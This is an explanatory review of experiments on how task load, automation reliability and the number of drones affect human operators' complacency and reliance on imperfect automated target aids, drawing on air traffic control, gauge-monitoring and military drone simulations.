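# How task load and the number of vehicles affect operators' reliance on imperfect target aids

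## What does a target aid do, and how is reliance on it measured?

A target aid is software that detects, marks or classifies possible targets for a human operator. The military calls it automated target recognition (ATR). The software takes in images from a drone's camera or another sensor and proposes, for example, a box around a vehicle or a recommendation to fire. Some of these proposals are wrong, and the operator has to notice which. An operator with one aircraft and one video feed can examine each image carefully. With four or eight aircraft and incoming messages, the operator has less time for each image and may begin to accept the software's output without looking at the image. Since the 1990s, psychologists and engineers have used simulators to find out whether that happens and how many of the software's mistakes operators then miss.

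The operator's job is still changing. When Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) reviewed the early experiments in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, the American Predator and Shadow drones each needed a crew of two, and the Pentagon already wanted one operator to control several drones. In November 2026 the US Department of War announced progress on its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office behind the programme's prize challenge, wants operators to command such fleets in plain language. Target aids are already in use in Ukraine. The Avengers platform there can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera feeds,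 an average of more than one a minute, and people still validate the targets, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine's Frontline*.

Officials and critics have both raised concerns about the demands on operators. On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer in the US Air Force, told a conference panel that cognitive load was overwhelming operators, and that connecting pilots to the drones now in production for them could "risk drowning people in the data". *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reported his remarks and noted that past proposals ranged from three to eight drones per crewed fighter. On 16 September 2026, the US Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Anna Mysyshyn,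 a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, questioned whether someone supervising several AI systems can recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before it does harm. She also said that an approval button does not by itself demonstrate control. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) covered her testimony. These statements express concern but do not measure reliance. They do not establish how often operators accept a wrong output or whether they do so more often with a larger fleet.

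### The operator's job

Engineers describe the work as supervisory control, in which the operator instructs the software that runs the vehicle, monitors it, and steps in when necessary. Cummings and colleagues describe the duties for a single drone as nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The next is navigation, which includes reaching waypoints on time and avoiding no-fly zones. The outermost is mission and payload management, which involves watching the sensors and deciding how to respond to what they detect. Health monitoring, which checks fuel, links and engines, runs alongside these loops and gets only occasional attention. When an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail too, and a person who has to fly an aircraft by hand has little attention left for its camera. One operator can therefore run several vehicles only if software handles the flying and routine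 navigation. This leaves the operator mostly with the outermost loop, where the target aid is used.

For example, in a simulation by Wohleber and colleagues (2019), reported in *Vigilance and Automation Dependence in Operation of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Systems*, 131 university students each supervised four drones for two hours. Their eight kinds of task included routing, surveillance, health checks and communication. The drones followed their routes without help. As they passed target locations, their images entered two queues, and the student opened the images one at a time.

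The weapon-release queue showed still photographs of terrain with two to seven tanks on it. Friendly and enemy tanks differed slightly in their dimensions and gun-barrel length. The aid drew red squares around the tanks it classed as enemy and recommended whether to authorise a strike; the student confirmed the recommendation or clicked the alternative. Each item expired after 20 seconds. In the other queue, the student had 30 seconds to count green diamonds among other green symbols laid over an image, and the software highlighted one of eight possible answers. Tasks of all kinds came at about two a minute. The experimenters chose this gentle pace because they wanted to study fatigue, and the participants were psychology students, so the numbers do not carry over directly to military crews. But most of the experiments on reliance use some version of this arrangement, with a queue of images,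 an aid that is sometimes wrong, a time limit and other tasks.

### Hits, misses and the alert threshold

Taken alone, the aid is a detector, so its output can be classified using the four outcomes of signal detection theory. When a target is present, the result is a hit if the aid marks it and a miss if it doesn't. When there is no target, the result is a false alarm if the aid marks something and a correct rejection if it marks nothing. Aid reliability is the share of all cases in which the output is correct, so it counts hits and correct rejections together. An aid failure is any case in which the output is wrong, whether through a missed target, a false alarm, or a wrong label, such as a miscount of the diamonds.

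Most target aids compute a score for how closely an object resembles a target and give an alert when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more real targets but also causes more false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*, built two aids that show this tradeoff in exact numbers. Their aids warned student pilots of approaching aircraft, not weapons targets, but the tradeoff is calculated the same way. Of 80 aircraft, 46 were on a path that would bring them too close (a conflict) and 34 were harmless.

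| | Neutral threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 36 | 42 |
| Misses | 10 | 4 |
| False alarms | 10 | 16 |
| Correct rejections | 24 | 18 |
| Aid reliability | 60 of 80 (75%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Hit rate (conflicts that set off an alert) | 78% | 91% |
| False-alarm rate (harmless aircraft that set off an alert) | 29% | 47% |
| Alerts that were right | 36 of 46 (78%) | 42 of 58 (72%) |
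| Silences that were right | 24 of 34 (71%) | 18 of 22 (82%) |

Both aids are 75% reliable, but an operator has reason to trust the low-threshold aid's silence more, and its alerts less, than the other aid's. A single reliability figure doesn't show this difference, which matters because operators respond differently to misses and false alarms.

Lowering the threshold did not make the detector much better or worse at telling conflicts from harmless traffic. The usual measure of that ability is sensitivity, written d′ and calculated as

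d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, along a normal curve. A detector that guesses has a d′ of zero. Wickens and Colcombe give 1.33 for the aid with the neutral threshold, and the same formula gives about 1.43 for the other. Better sensors or better algorithms raise d′. Moving the threshold, in the ideal case, only exchanges one sort of error for the other.

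Designers tend to set the threshold low because they assume a miss is worse than a false alarm. The rarer targets are, the larger the share of alerts that are false. In the cockpit experiment, more than half the aircraft were conflicts. Suppose instead that 10 images in 1,000 contain a target, and that the low-threshold aid keeps its hit rate of 91% and its false alarm rate of 47%. It then gives about 9 correct alerts and 466 false ones, so roughly one alert in fifty is correct. Wickens and Colcombe cite real air traffic control equipment in which well over half the alarms may be false.

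Wickens and Dixon pooled 20 studies and estimated that an aid's break-even point is about 70% reliability, below which people did worse with the aid than without it. Wohleber and colleagues chose their two reliability levels, 60% and 86.7%, to fall on either side of this point. Wickens and Colcombe note evidence that people may keep following an aid's advice below this point, even when they would do better to ignore it.

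### Consent and exception

Under management by consent, the system acts on the aid's recommendation only after the operator approves it, whereas under management by exception, the system acts unless the operator stops it in time. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) places consent at about levels 3 to 5 and exception at about level 6 on a ten-level scale of automation, which runs from fully manual work to a computer that ignores the human.

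The difference is greatest for items the operator never gets to. The simulation with the tanks used consent, so an unopened item expired and no strike followed. Under exception, the same item would count as approved. An operator too busy to open items therefore fails to act under consent but lets any errors through under exception. Cummings and colleagues give a case from the Iraq war, when a US Patriot missile battery working by exception shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Operators had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's solution. The veto rule was not the only cause, since the displays were confusing and often wrong, and the crews lacked training.

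In a survey of airline pilots that Chen and colleagues describe, most preferred management by consent under normal circumstances because it left them with more control, but they preferred management by exception when time was short and workload was high.

### Load, workload and the words for reliance

Task load means the demands placed on the operator from outside, such as the number of tasks or events per minute. Workload means the effort the operator experiences in meeting those demands. Experimenters set the task load and ask participants about their workload, most often with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Despite its name, the NASA-TLX is a workload questionnaire, in which participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration from 0 to 100. Wohleber and colleagues used the unweighted average of the six ratings.

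The number of vehicles and task load are also separate variables. Adding a drone usually adds work, but how much depends on what the drone can do unaided, and work can increase without a new drone. In *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation*, a doctoral dissertation that used the same simulator, Lin (2017) raised task load by making events in the additional tasks more frequent, and participants reported higher workload and distress. Lin also varied the level of automation, which changed how participants relied on the aid but not their workload ratings, so a workload score cannot replace a measure of reliance.

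Researchers are less consistent in their terms for how the operator responds to the aid. Checking means looking at the underlying image or data before accepting or rejecting the output. Reliance, in the everyday sense, means acting on the output without adequate checking. Many researchers follow the psychologist Joachim Meyer in using the word more narrowly, to mean assuming that nothing is there because the aid has given no alert. A clearer name for this is reliance on silence. Its counterpart, compliance, means acting on an alert. An operator can show a lot of one and little of the other, for instance by ignoring alerts from an aid that constantly raises false alarms while trusting it never to miss a tank. A third term, dependence, often means only that the operator's answers match the aid's, which "agreement rate" describes better.

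Complacency is monitoring an automated system less than is warranted, so that its failures go unnoticed or are noticed late. Some classic experiments found it only when participants had several tasks at once. How much monitoring is warranted depends partly on the aid, since operators can't check everything and accepting the aid's answer may be sensible if it spots targets better than they do. Chen and colleagues say that operators should ideally intervene only when their own decision is more likely to be correct than the aid's. People depart from this rule both by using an aid too much, which is called misuse, and by using it too little, which is called disuse. Small features of the display can shift an operator from one to the other. In experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, which the Army review summarises, participants who decided before seeing the aid's answer tended to stick with their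 own judgement even when it was worse. When the aid's answer appeared together with the image, they tended to follow it too much.

### What agreement can hide

The agreement rate is the easiest measure to collect, because the software logs every click. Wohleber and colleagues calculated it as the percentage of trials on which the participant confirmed the aid's decision. It is also the easiest to misread, because operators with the same rate can differ widely in accuracy. If an aid is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases and an operator agrees with it 80 times, the 20 disagreements may fall on exactly the aid's 20 errors, which makes the operator right every time. They could also fall on 20 correct outputs, so that the operator accepts every error, rejects 20 correct answers and scores 60%.

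If *x* of the 20 rejected outputs were wrong, the operator gets 60 + 2*x* cases right. An operator who rejects 20 outputs at random will reject 4 wrong ones on average.

| What the operator does | Agreement rate | Aid failures caught | Correct outputs rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects exactly the errors | 80% | 20 of 20 | 0 | 100% |
| Rejects 20 outputs at random (average) | 80% | 4 of 20 | 16 | 68% |
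| Rejects 20 correct outputs | 80% | 0 of 20 | 20 | 60% |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0 of 20 | 0 | 80% |

Accuracy alone can also mislead, because an operator who accepts everything without checking still scores higher than one who rejects at random. The agreement rate is informative only when compared with the aid's reliability. If the aid is right 60% of the time, an operator who agrees with it in 87% of cases must have accepted at least 27 of every 40 wrong answers. An operator with the same agreement rate could have made no mistakes if the aid is right 87% of the time.

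A more direct measure is detection of aid failures, which is the share of the aid's wrong outputs that the operator catches. But good aids seldom fail. In the tank simulation, each queue delivered seven to nine items every 15 minutes, or 56 to 72 over the two-hour session. At 86.7% reliability, the aid would fail about seven to ten times per person, so catching one more or one fewer failure changes that person's score by ten percentage points or more. Researchers need many participants, or an unrealistically bad aid, to get a steady figure.

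Response time is easy to record but hard to interpret. A very quick click on a difficult image suggests that the operator didn't look at it. A slow click may mean that the operator was checking carefully, distrusted the alarm, or had their hands busy with another task. In Wickens and Colcombe's study, student pilots steered a cursor with a joystick while watching for traffic, and they responded to conflicts more slowly when the cursor was harder to control. They also had a reason to wait, because the flight paths became clearer with time.

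Eye tracking comes closest to directly observing whether operators check the aid's answers. An eye tracker records dwell time, the share of time the eyes rest on each part of the display. This shows whether the operator looked at the raw image before answering, but not whether they took in what was there. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which people monitoring video from an air and a ground vehicle often failed to notice that a target icon had moved on the map.

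Neglect, which means leaving an item unopened until its time runs out, should be counted separately because it distorts the other measures. If an operator ignores 20 of 100 items and accepts the aid's answer on the other 80 without looking, agreement is 100% of the answered items but 80% of all items. The lower figure makes the operator look more independent of the aid, although only the denominator has changed.

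Finally, trust ratings come from questionnaires and measure an attitude. They help explain why people do or don't use an aid, but people don't always act in line with their ratings. Lee and Moray found that operators weighed trust against confidence in their own ability, and tended to work manually when their self-confidence was greater. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues that the Army review cites, participants knew that a target aid was better at the task than they were, but 84% of them still tended to use it too little.

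## Does complacency appear only when the operator has several tasks?

In the late 1980s the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing software to warn air traffic controllers when two aircraft might collide. Controllers would still have to spot the cases the software missed, but there was concern that they would stop looking. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, tested this with people whose only task was to watch one screen.

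Forty university students each sat at a mock radar console for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, each with a label giving its altitude and speed. The students had to notice when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude, which meant comparing the numbers over and over. They also had to report when three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude, which was easy to see. Half of the students worked unaided. The other half had an aid that announced same-altitude pairs in a corner of the screen. It announced 22 of the 24 pairs, missing one in the first 30 minutes and one in the last 15. A missed pair stayed on the screen for up to 90 seconds.

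The aid missed two pairs, one early in the session and one late. All 20 students in each group caught the early pair, while 15 aided students and 16 unaided students caught the late one. Overall, the aided group caught 87.5% of the missed pairs and the unaided group caught 90%. Thackray and Touchstone had predicted that the students would depend on the aid more as the session went on, but the only clear difference between the groups came early. Aided students took an average of 28 seconds to notice the first missed pair, compared with 14 seconds for unaided students. For the last one, the averages were 26 and 24 seconds, too close to count as a difference.

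An experiment with two failures per person could easily have missed a moderate effect. The instructions may also have kept the students alert. Thackray and Touchstone had told the aided group that backing up the aid was an important part of the job, and both groups reported similar effort and attentiveness afterwards. The screen layout probably helped too. The Xs appeared exactly where the altitude was normally shown, so a student looking for Xs was already looking at the numbers that would reveal a missed pair.

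### The same gauges with and without other work

Four years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments that became the standard evidence on the question. In the first, people did two other tasks while software monitored the engine gauges. In the second, the gauges were their only task. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, had already described the first experiment in some detail.

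Twenty-four adults worked on a simple flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a drifting symbol in the centre of a window (tracking). They also switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level (fuel management), while the flow rates changed and a pump occasionally stopped working. Meanwhile, the software monitored four temperature and pressure gauges. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a pointer moved away from its normal position. When the software detected the fault, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. When the software missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the operator had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the program reset the gauge.

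The software's reliability stayed constant for one group. It caught 14 of every 16 faults (87.5%) for half of this group and 9 of 16 (56.25%) for the other half. Reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes for the second group. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions, and the experimenters switched the software off for the last 20 minutes. They had told participants to concentrate on tracking and fuel because the gauges were automated, but also that the software was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

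On average, operators caught about 33% of the software's failures when its reliability was constant and about 82% when it alternated. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every ten-minute block after that. When the software stopped working altogether, the constant group improved but still did worse than the alternating group. Within the constant group, detection rates did not differ significantly between people whose software missed seven faults in every ten minutes and people whose software missed two.

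Parasuraman and colleagues had expected results to differ between constant and alternating reliability. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", in which a person forms a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and similar encounters later reinforce that view. Software whose reliability keeps changing would, by this reasoning, prevent a fixed view from forming. The results are consistent with this idea, but the experiment measured only how many faults people caught, not what they believed about the software.

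In the second experiment, 16 people watched the gauges and had no other task. They caught nearly all of the software's failures, whether its reliability was constant or alternating.

| Situation | Faults the operator caught |
|---|---|
| Three tasks, no automation (practice) | High in both groups |
| Three tasks, gauges automated, constant reliability | About 33% of those the software missed |
| Three tasks, gauges automated, alternating reliability | About 82% of those the software missed |
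| Gauges only, automated, either pattern | Nearly all of those the software missed |

Detection of automation failures collapsed when people had other tasks, the gauges were automated and the automation behaved the same way throughout. The extra tasks alone did not cause this, because the same people had monitored the gauges well by hand while tracking and managing fuel. People who had only the automated gauges to watch caught the failures, so automation alone did not cause it either.

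The constant group also seems to have had attention to spare. The alternating group caught far more faults and did no worse at tracking or fuel management, so better monitoring apparently did not impair anything else the experimenters measured. If the constant group had simply been too busy to look at the gauges, the alternating group's extra monitoring should have worsened its performance on other tasks.

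Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, objected to calling such results complacency. A missed fault shows that the operator did not respond, but not that they monitored too little, because nobody had worked out how much monitoring the situation warranted. The objection has some force here. The experimenters had told people to put the other two tasks first, and a missed fault did no damage because the program reset the gauge after ten seconds. An operator could reasonably have decided to check the gauges only occasionally. But the alternating group, with the same instructions and consequences, monitored the gauges much better without neglecting the other tasks.

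A rough calculation gives a sense of how occasional those looks might have been. Suppose that an operator looks at the gauges at regular intervals of *T* seconds, that *T* is at least 10, and that every look at a displaced pointer reveals the fault. Faults last ten seconds, so

share of faults caught = 10 / *T*.

Catching 33% would then mean looking about every 30 seconds, and catching 82% would mean looking about every 12 seconds. Real operators don't look at such regular intervals, and eye-tracking studies suggest that people can look at a fault without noticing it, so these figures are not estimates of how often participants looked.

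The radar experiment is hard to compare with this one because the radar conflicts lasted 90 seconds and the gauge faults only ten. Someone who checked every 30 seconds would miss two-thirds of the gauge faults but would have at least two chances to catch any radar conflict. Some of the apparent difference between one task and three may therefore come from how long the faults lasted. That explanation doesn't apply to the contrast between the two gauge experiments, so they are better evidence than the radar study that having other tasks matters.

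### How often the automation fails

Even the better software in the 1993 experiment missed two faults every ten minutes. Workplace equipment usually fails far less often, and operators might become more complacent with it or find a rare failure more striking. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the automation fail once per session. About half of the people doing several tasks caught the failure. Each person had only one failure to catch per session, so the figure describes the group and is weak evidence about any one operator. Still, it indicates that poor monitoring does not depend on people getting used to frequent errors.

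Bailey and Scerbo (2007) also tested whether people would notice a single failure, this time over three sessions. Their participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays. People who reported more trust in the automation tended to monitor it less effectively. By contrast, the trust ratings of the Army aviators described below did not predict how much they used automation. Monitoring and use are separate behaviours, though, so trust could be related to one and not the other.

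The level of reliability may matter more than the 1993 result suggests. In a similar multitask experiment, May and colleagues (1993) found that people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they monitored by hand. Singh, Tiwari and Singh later tested 120 non-pilots at low, moderate and high reliability, and found more complacency when reliability was high and constant. The earlier comparison between 87.5% and 56.25% used only the constant-reliability half of a 24-person experiment, so it may have been too small to detect the difference. Under high constant reliability, participants in the larger study also reported lower workload after the session than before it, so a low workload rating may mean that the operator has stopped doing part of the job.

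Higher reliability can still be better overall, because it leaves fewer errors for the operator to catch. If an operator catches a third of the software's misses, together they detect about 92% of faults when the software detects 87.5%, but only about 71% when it detects 56.25%. Software that alternates between these two levels detects 72% on average, but with an operator who catches 82% of its misses, the total is about 95%. Parasuraman and colleagues found better combined performance with alternating reliability. These figures show how much an operator's checking can contribute, though it would not be sensible to make an aid worse every other ten minutes to get this benefit.

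Constant behaviour can also be less of a problem when operators know why the automation behaves as it does. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) repeated the gauge experiments and again found that operators monitored highly reliable automation poorly, particularly when they received no explanation of its behaviour. An operator who knows when an aid is likely to fail has a reason to look more carefully at those times, even if it has worked well so far.

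### Display position and practice

In the original simulation, people might have missed the failures because the automated gauges were at the edge of the screen, away from the manual tasks. Singh (1997) tested this in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency* by moving the gauges to the centre. Twelve non-pilots completed four half-hour sessions over two days, doing the tracking and fuel tasks by hand as before. Six worked with automation that had a constant reliability of 87.5%, and six with the alternating pattern.

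Monitoring was again poor under constant reliability and adequate under alternating reliability, and the difference again did not come from people sacrificing one task for another or trading speed for accuracy. Putting the gauges in the middle of the screen was not enough to solve the problem, though with six people per condition, the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit. Rearranging a drone operator's windows may therefore not be enough either.

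In one experiment covered by *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2008), people practised all three tasks by hand for either 30 or 60 minutes before the software took over the gauges, and the longer practice did not reduce complacency. In a later series, people with longer training caught slightly more failures, but the difference was not statistically significant, and detection got worse over the sessions. Feedback on performance made no difference to how many failures people caught.

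These experiments gave people more time on the same tasks but did not teach them how to divide their attention. They also had no condition in which monitoring was the only task, so they show that complacency persists in multitask work but not how often it occurs in single-task work.

### Do pilots do any better?

Most of the participants so far were students or other people with no flying experience. Pilots are trained to scan instruments, but they showed much the same pattern as non-pilots when Singh and several of the original team gave them the multitask simulation, in a study published in the 1990s. Galster and Parasuraman (2001) also found signs of complacency in general aviation pilots qualified to fly on instruments when automation monitored the engine. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that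 complacency affects both novices and experts.

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators, who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours, on a version of the same simulation. It had four subtasks: watching gauges, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. Unlike the earlier participants, the aviators could automate any subtask whenever they wanted. When their performance fell below a set threshold, they also received a prompt to do so, which they could accept or ignore.

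Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, two with automation at 70% reliability and two at 90%. Difficulty changed during each trial in one of two orders, coded 3-9-6-9-3 and 9-3-9-6-9. Neither reliability nor the order of difficulty significantly affected how much the aviators used the automation. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels of reliability may have seemed good enough.

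Comparing the two task-load sequences tests whether the order of light, medium and heavy periods mattered. Both sequences contained all three, and their average levels differed only slightly (6 and 7.2). The comparison therefore doesn't test whether an aviator uses more automation in a heavy period than in a light one.

The aviators' own workload ratings are more relevant to that question. They averaged about 21 when aviators followed a prompt and about 16 when they did not, and the team still found the association when it used a second statistical method. Busy operators may well take help when the system offers it. But the experimenters didn't assign people to high or low workload in this comparison, so something else, such as a difficult moment in the trial, could have affected both the rating and the choice to follow the prompt.

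Whether the aviators chose to automate a subtask without a prompt depended mostly on which subtask it was. With 17 people and four trials, there were 68 opportunities to automate each subtask.

| Subtask | Aviator turned on automation unprompted |
|---|---|
| Resource management | 59 of 68 (87%) |
| Tracking | 51 of 68 (75%) |
| Communications | 25 of 68 (37%) |
| Watching the gauges | 24 of 68 (35%) |

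In the 1993 experiment, people had to do the tracking and fuel management by hand while software watched the gauges. Given a choice, the Army aviators usually automated the jobs that needed constant adjustment and watched the gauges themselves. The standard experiments may therefore have tested a division of work that experienced pilots would tend to avoid, although a drone operator whose target aid is always on has no such choice.

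Aviators who said beforehand that they generally trusted technology gave the automation higher trust ratings after the trials. But neither their general trust nor their ratings predicted how long they kept the automation on, whether they turned it on themselves, or whether they accepted a prompt. With only 17 participants, the study can't rule out a weak relationship.

Using the automation improved performance, and ten percentage points more time with it switched on went with a task score about one point higher. Workload ratings did not fall, and Ranes and colleagues suggest that this was because the aviators continued to supervise the automation. That is plausible, but the analysis did not include the eye-tracking data the researchers had collected or count how many automation errors the aviators caught. The researchers measured reliance as the share of time that automation was on, but a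 person can leave automation on while checking it closely or while ignoring it. All the aviators had four subtasks throughout, so the study can't show whether they would have behaved differently with one.

### "Only" or "mainly"?

The evidence suggests that complacency appears mainly when the operator has several tasks, but doesn't establish that it appears only then. The 2010 review states that complacency occurs under multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. The gauge experiments are the best support for the stricter view that it occurs only under such load, since the same automation produced poor monitoring with two other tasks and very good monitoring without them. But the evidence that complacency disappears with a single task is thin. It comes largely from 16 people watching gauges and 20 people using the radar aid. The gauge failures were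 frequent, and the radar failures stayed on the screen for a minute and a half. Even so, people with the radar aid were slow to notice its first failure.

People can also rely too much on an aid when they have a single task. In the experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues described earlier, participants only had to judge images, yet they followed the aid too much when its answer appeared with the picture. Some researchers call accepting an aid's wrong answer automation bias, to distinguish it from complacency, such as failing to look at a gauge. With a target aid, though, both errors lead the operator to rely on it without adequate checking.

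Researchers also name causes of complacency other than competing tasks. Parasuraman and Riley list workload and the automation's reliability and consistency. The psychologists who developed a questionnaire to measure people's potential for complacency argued that such attitudes affect behaviour only under certain conditions, including high workload, fatigue, inexperience with the equipment and poor communication. Singh and colleagues cite work suggesting that low workload can also lead to complacency. A quiet shift may well make people inattentive, but it is hard to blame the automation for that. In the radar study, students without an aid were missing conflicts about as often by the end of two hours as those with one.

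These findings don't show that each extra task makes monitoring worse. The 1993 comparison was only between one task and three, so monitoring might decline steadily as tasks accumulate, or it might drop sharply with the first competing task and change little afterwards. The kind of task could also matter more than the number. Tracking needs the eyes and one hand almost continuously, while fuel management can wait for a few seconds. In a separate experiment in the Navy report, people monitored the gauges more accurately when software took over the tracking, although this advantage faded with practice. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter would have to add tasks one at a time while keeping the automated task the same. Adding vehicles differs from adding tasks, because each new vehicle can bring more images to check as well as other kinds of work.

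### From gauges to target images

When the software misses a gauge fault, it stays silent and the green light remains on, so an operator who does nothing misses the fault too. In the terms used for target aids, the gauge experiments measured reliance on silence, because the software's only errors were missed faults. A target aid's false alarm is different because it gives the operator something to examine, such as a red square around a friendly tank.

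In the tank simulation, students saw the aid's answer whenever they opened an item, whereas a displaced pointer on a gauge could go unnoticed. A student who failed to check the answer probably looked at the picture too briefly before clicking. Other tasks could encourage this by leaving less time for each picture, and a tank's gun barrel takes longer to judge than a pointer's position. An operator with several other tasks might therefore check images even less thoroughly than gauges. But the picture, unlike the gauges, is already in front of the operator at the moment of decision, which could make checking more likely.

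## Where do attention and trust go when load rises?

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explains poor monitoring as a process that reinforces itself. For example, when a drone operator has to answer messages and reroute aircraft by hand, these tasks compete with the target aid's images for the operator's attention. Because the operator trusts the aid, they give the images less attention, perhaps by glancing at each one or examining only a few. The aid is usually right and the operator seldom notices when it isn't, so they become more convinced that looking less is safe. When the aid eventually marks the wrong vehicle, they approve it. If the operator does notice a failure, they trust the aid less and pay more attention to the images again.

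An operator who checks only a small share of an aid's outputs could overestimate its reliability. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time and an operator examines 20 of every 100 outputs at random. On average, five of the 100 outputs are wrong and the operator finds one of them. An operator who remembers one error in 100 outputs will think the aid is 99% reliable. The chance that an operator finds no errors in the 20 checked outputs is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

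It is harder to establish whether operators draw that lesson. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, found that monitoring got worse as people gained experience with the system. In the 1993 gauge experiment, the constant and alternating groups differed significantly only after the first ten minutes. Both results fit the explanation, but fatigue or boredom could also make monitoring worse over time.

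### Looking less, and looking without noticing

The best evidence that experts look less at the raw data when they have an aid comes from air traffic control. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In a second experiment, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict without it. Controllers who missed the conflict when the aid failed had looked at the radar less than they did under manual control.

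This matches the account's prediction, and the participants were professionals doing a version of their own job. But the comparison covers one conflict and only the controllers who missed it. It also doesn't show that they looked at the radar less because they trusted the aid, since an aid can take up attention simply by giving people something else to look at.

In *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014) tried to explain why aircraft in Swedish airspace came too close to each other in 2011 and 2012 even though the conflict detection tool was working as designed. They suggest that the more time controllers spend examining conflicts the tool presents, the less time they may have to look for conflicts themselves. A drone operator working through a queue of red squares could likewise stop searching the rest of each image without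 trusting the aid any more than before.

In an experiment reported in *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people supervised several automated displays with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. They divided their gaze about equally among the displays. If trust in each display had determined how much they watched it, they should have watched the most reliable one least. Their detection of failures also hardly varied with reliability, but they caught fewer failures when workload was high. The researchers concluded that people tend to trust such a system as a whole rather than judging each part separately.

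People can apparently look at a fault without noticing it, so looking less is only part of the problem. Duley and colleagues (1997), whose work the 2010 review draws on, overlaid the automated gauges on the tracking task, so that people doing the tracking were already looking at the right part of the screen. They still monitored the gauges poorly. This makes it unlikely that people were just not looking quite far enough, a possibility left open by Singh's experiment with gauges in the centre of the screen.

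The overlay resembles a target aid's display, which draws its red square on the same image the operator is supposed to check. Having the image in view when deciding therefore doesn't ensure that the operator examines the tank inside the square.

### Is trust the cause?

Bailey and Scerbo's work is the main support for the idea that trust reduces monitoring. Across two studies, trust rose and monitoring performance fell as the automation became more reliable. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), the dissertation behind the paper, reports that poorer monitoring went with more trust, more confidence and more frequent use of automation.

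However, reliability could cause both changes. People have good reason to trust a system that seldom fails, and rare failures can be harder to notice whether or not the operator trusts the system. The differences between individuals are more informative, but people who report more trust may also differ in other ways, such as how carefully they work. A stronger test would keep the aid's reliability the same and change only what people believe about it. People in these studies also did worse when the monitoring itself was more mentally demanding, which Bailey counted among the most important influences on performance.

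In another team's experiment, trust appeared to make little difference to how well people monitored automation (*Effects Of Automation Reliability And Trust On System Monitoring Performance*, 2018). The experiment had three 30-minute trials of simulated flight tasks, with automation that was either 50% or 90% reliable. People monitored the more reliable automation less well, as in Bailey and Scerbo's studies.

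Research on where people look gives more support for a link between trust and attention. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of methods, cites work in which people who trusted automation more monitored it less. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation*, drivers with low trust scanned the areas relevant to driving more often, while drivers with high trust spent longer watching unrelated videos. These drivers could choose between watching the road and watching videos. An operator whose manual task needs constant correction has less choice, so trust may matter more when people have attention to spare. Some researchers also use gaze to measure trust, assuming that people who look less trust more, but they cannot then use the same gaze data to test whether trust affects looking.

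### When tracking gets harder

Karpinsky and colleagues (2018) had participants do the tracking task from the gauge experiments while an aid with 70% reliability helped them monitor the gauges. When the target needed more frequent corrections, participants looked at the gauges less and trusted the aid less, although its reliability had not changed. This suggests that higher load does not reduce checking by increasing trust.

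*Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk* (Sato, Yamani and colleagues, 2019) describes the three kinds of trust that this line of research measures. Performance-based trust concerns what the automation does, process-based trust how it works, and purpose-based trust why its designers built it. Karpinsky and colleagues found that harder tracking lowered trust in the aid's performance and process but not in its purpose. They reasoned that people who watched the aid less formed a mistaken view of how it behaved.

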